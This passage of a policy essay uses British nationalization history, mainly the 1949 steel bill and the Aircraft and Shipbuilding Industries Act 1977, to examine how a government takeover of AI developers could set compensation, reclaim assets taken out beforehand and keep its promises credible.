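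A standstill with a future start date could also cause the rush it was meant to prevent, because companies would want to be ahead when it began. Legislators could avoid this by first passing a short standstill law that takes effect immediately, then debating the takeover. But leading companies might welcome a long debate, because the standstill would meanwhile protect them from challengers.

### Paying a price from before the announcement

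When the state buys a company, the valuation date determines whether the owners profit from rushing. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion when the government announces a takeover, and it adds $20 billion by rushing. If the state pays the value on the day of the takeover, the owners gain the extra $20 billion. If it pays the value from before the announcement, they get $100 billion whether or not they rush, and g and s are both zero for any value added between the announcement and the takeover.

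Britain's *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977* based compensation for listed companies on their average share price on Wednesdays from September 1973 to 27 February 1974, the day before the election that brought Labour back to power. For unlisted companies, the government and a shareholders' representative had to agree what the price would have been if their shares had been listed, or let arbitrators decide. A similar rule could work for AI developers whose shares don't trade on an exchange, though their values can change so fast that even a few months would matter.

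The steel bill valued shares at a later date. According to Hansard, shareholders would get the average price from October 1948 or from before the 1945 election, whichever was higher. October 1948 was a year after the prime minister had confirmed that nationalization was coming, so owners had time to push the price up. Osbert Peake, an opposition member, warned that cement and insurance companies, which expected to be next, now had a reason to raise their share prices by raising dividends.

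A fixed price also discourages useful investment. The 1977 act partly addressed this problem by counting new shares at their issue price. If a company worth £100 million sold £30 million of new shares to build a dock, its owners would receive £130 million, which would return the new money but give them no profit on it. A company that paid for the dock from its own profits would get no such credit.

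Inflation also reduced the value of the old price. British prices rose by about 80 percent between January 1974 and April 1977, when the state took over the aircraft companies. In *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom*, former owners told the European Court of Human Rights that they accepted the nationalization but considered the compensation grossly inadequate. The owners of the shipbuilder Scott Lithgow had received £2.5 million, according to the European Commission of Human Rights' *Scotts' of Greenock (Est'd 1711) Ltd and Lithgows Limited v. United Kingdom*. The court ruled for the government in 1986. American courts might be less accommodating, because they normally measure compensation by a property's value when the government takes it.

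### Recovering what owners took out

Owners can still gain by taking assets out of a company before the state buys it. The 1977 act used a series of earlier dates to prevent this.

| Date | Effect under the 1977 act |
|---|---|
| September 1973 to February 1974 | Share prices set the compensation |
| After 27 February 1974 | The state deducted excessive dividends and other payouts from compensation |
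| After 31 July 1974 (ships) or 4 November 1974 (aircraft) | The state could recover factories, patents and know-how that companies had transferred |
| After 17 March 1975, for most companies | Directors had to repay excessive dividends, and arbitrators could order repayment of other losses |

Broadly, a company could pay out no more than its profit for the year or its earlier yearly dividend, whichever was less. The act also covered unusual contracts that were likely to lose money. Arbitrators could let such a contract stand if the company hadn't meant to defeat the act or any provision it could reasonably have anticipated. Directors therefore couldn't excuse a contract simply because they had signed it before the act became law.

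The Sanders stock tax has no such clause for dividends. In the earlier example, the owners of a $100 billion company gained $10 billion by paying themselves $20 billion before the tax. If the Treasury counted that payment, it would take $50 billion of the remaining $80 billion. The owners would have $30 billion in shares and $20 billion in cash, the same $50 billion total they would have had by waiting.

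The steel bill let the new public owner challenge imprudent contracts signed after 21 October 1947, the day of the prime minister's statement. Strauss admitted that the bill left some loopholes open because closing them all would have hampered ordinary business. He threatened a further, retrospective bill if companies used them. Some companies were already moving their steelmaking into new subsidiaries. He was prepared to accept such a split if there were good economic reasons for it and both parts could survive alone.

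These clauses can catch innocent people. In Hansard's *Clause 22* debate, opponents objected that a director might have to pay for a deal they had voted against or known nothing about. Ian Mikardo, a Labour member, replied that directors might refuse to read a paper so they could later plead ignorance. Another objection, in Hansard (1949), was that companies would "remain in anxiety" about whether their current dealings would stand. A company could avoid most of that uncertainty by asking the minister to approve a deal. The 1977 act had a similar approval process and generally gave the new owner only nine months after a takeover to bring a challenge.

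For AI companies, recovering assets may not be enough. The 1977 act defines know-how as industrial information and techniques, which might cover a model's weights. But a court that orders a company to return the weights can't be sure that nobody abroad has kept a copy. A government would need to stop weights from being transferred abroad in the first place.

### Whether companies deserve protection from new laws

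Kaplow's case against protecting companies from legal change supports most of these remedies. He argues that it is circular to defend exemptions by saying that owners relied on the old law, because owners who know that laws change can count on an exemption only if they expect the government to grant one. Someone deciding whether to train as a doctor already has to guess at future taxes, insurance rules and immigration law. He also thinks that applying a law to past conduct may sometimes be the best policy.

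Saul Levmore defends backdated taxes in *The Case for Retroactive Taxation* (1993). They are attractive because an unexpected tax can't distort choices people have already made. But if a government imposes them repeatedly, people will come to expect them and start avoiding whatever they think it will tax next.

Kaplow also discusses a proposal by Jill Fisch (1997) to protect people who relied on long-settled law that seemed very unlikely to change. He objects that the chance of reform rises before the reform happens, so her principle would stop applying before the law changed. That may be an advantage for a state-control trigger, because an early cut-off can protect a company that built when a takeover seemed remote and still deny protection to one that built because it expected the takeover.

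Whether to compensate companies depends largely on whether the government can be trusted. If it changes laws only for good reasons, companies should plan for those changes. If officials might seize a company to punish a critic or raise money easily, full compensation at least makes such abuse expensive. In a later article, Kaplow urges scholars to state these assumptions openly. He concedes that people sometimes misread his 1986 article, in part because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

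### Promises a government may not keep

A government has reason to promise companies generous terms before they invest and to break the promise afterwards. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and will be worth $13 billion. If the government promises to take only 10 percent, the owners expect to keep $11.7 billion, so they build. Once the data centre is finished, they can't get their money back, and the government could take half its value without losing the data centre. The owners would be left with $6.5 billion. If they see a one-in-three chance of this in advance, they expect to keep slightly less than $10 billion on average, so they don't build.

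In May 1946 the British government wanted steelmakers to modernize before it nationalized them, and it promised "proper allowance" in the compensation for approved spending from then on. Peake said that over four years the companies had put £15 million of profits back into their businesses, more than they paid in ordinary dividends. The nationalization bill then based compensation on share prices, with no separate credit for the spending.

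Peake accused the government of breaking its promise. Glenvil Hall, speaking for the Treasury, replied that the new equipment had already raised the share prices. That is doubtful, because some of the equipment had not yet earned anything, and shareholders who were better off with the 1945 price received nothing for later spending. The House of Commons voted 325 to 158 to reject Peake's amendment, which would have valued the companies' assets directly.

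A company that distrusts the government's promises will prefer projects that pay back quickly or that it can move abroad. An AI developer might rent computing power in another country instead of building at home, or release a model early to earn what it can. So it could hurry even if the law treated early and late builders alike.

A government may also break its word by sparing a company that hospitals and ministries have come to depend on. If hospitals and ministries were required to keep a second supplier, the government could more easily carry out a threat to exempt no one, and companies would be more likely to believe it.

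Fixing the compensation formula in law and sending disputes to arbitrators, as the 1977 act did, makes it harder for a minister to change the terms. But a later legislature can still repeal the law. For example, the Conservatives returned to power in 1951, and in 1953 they passed a law to sell the nationalized steel companies back to private owners.
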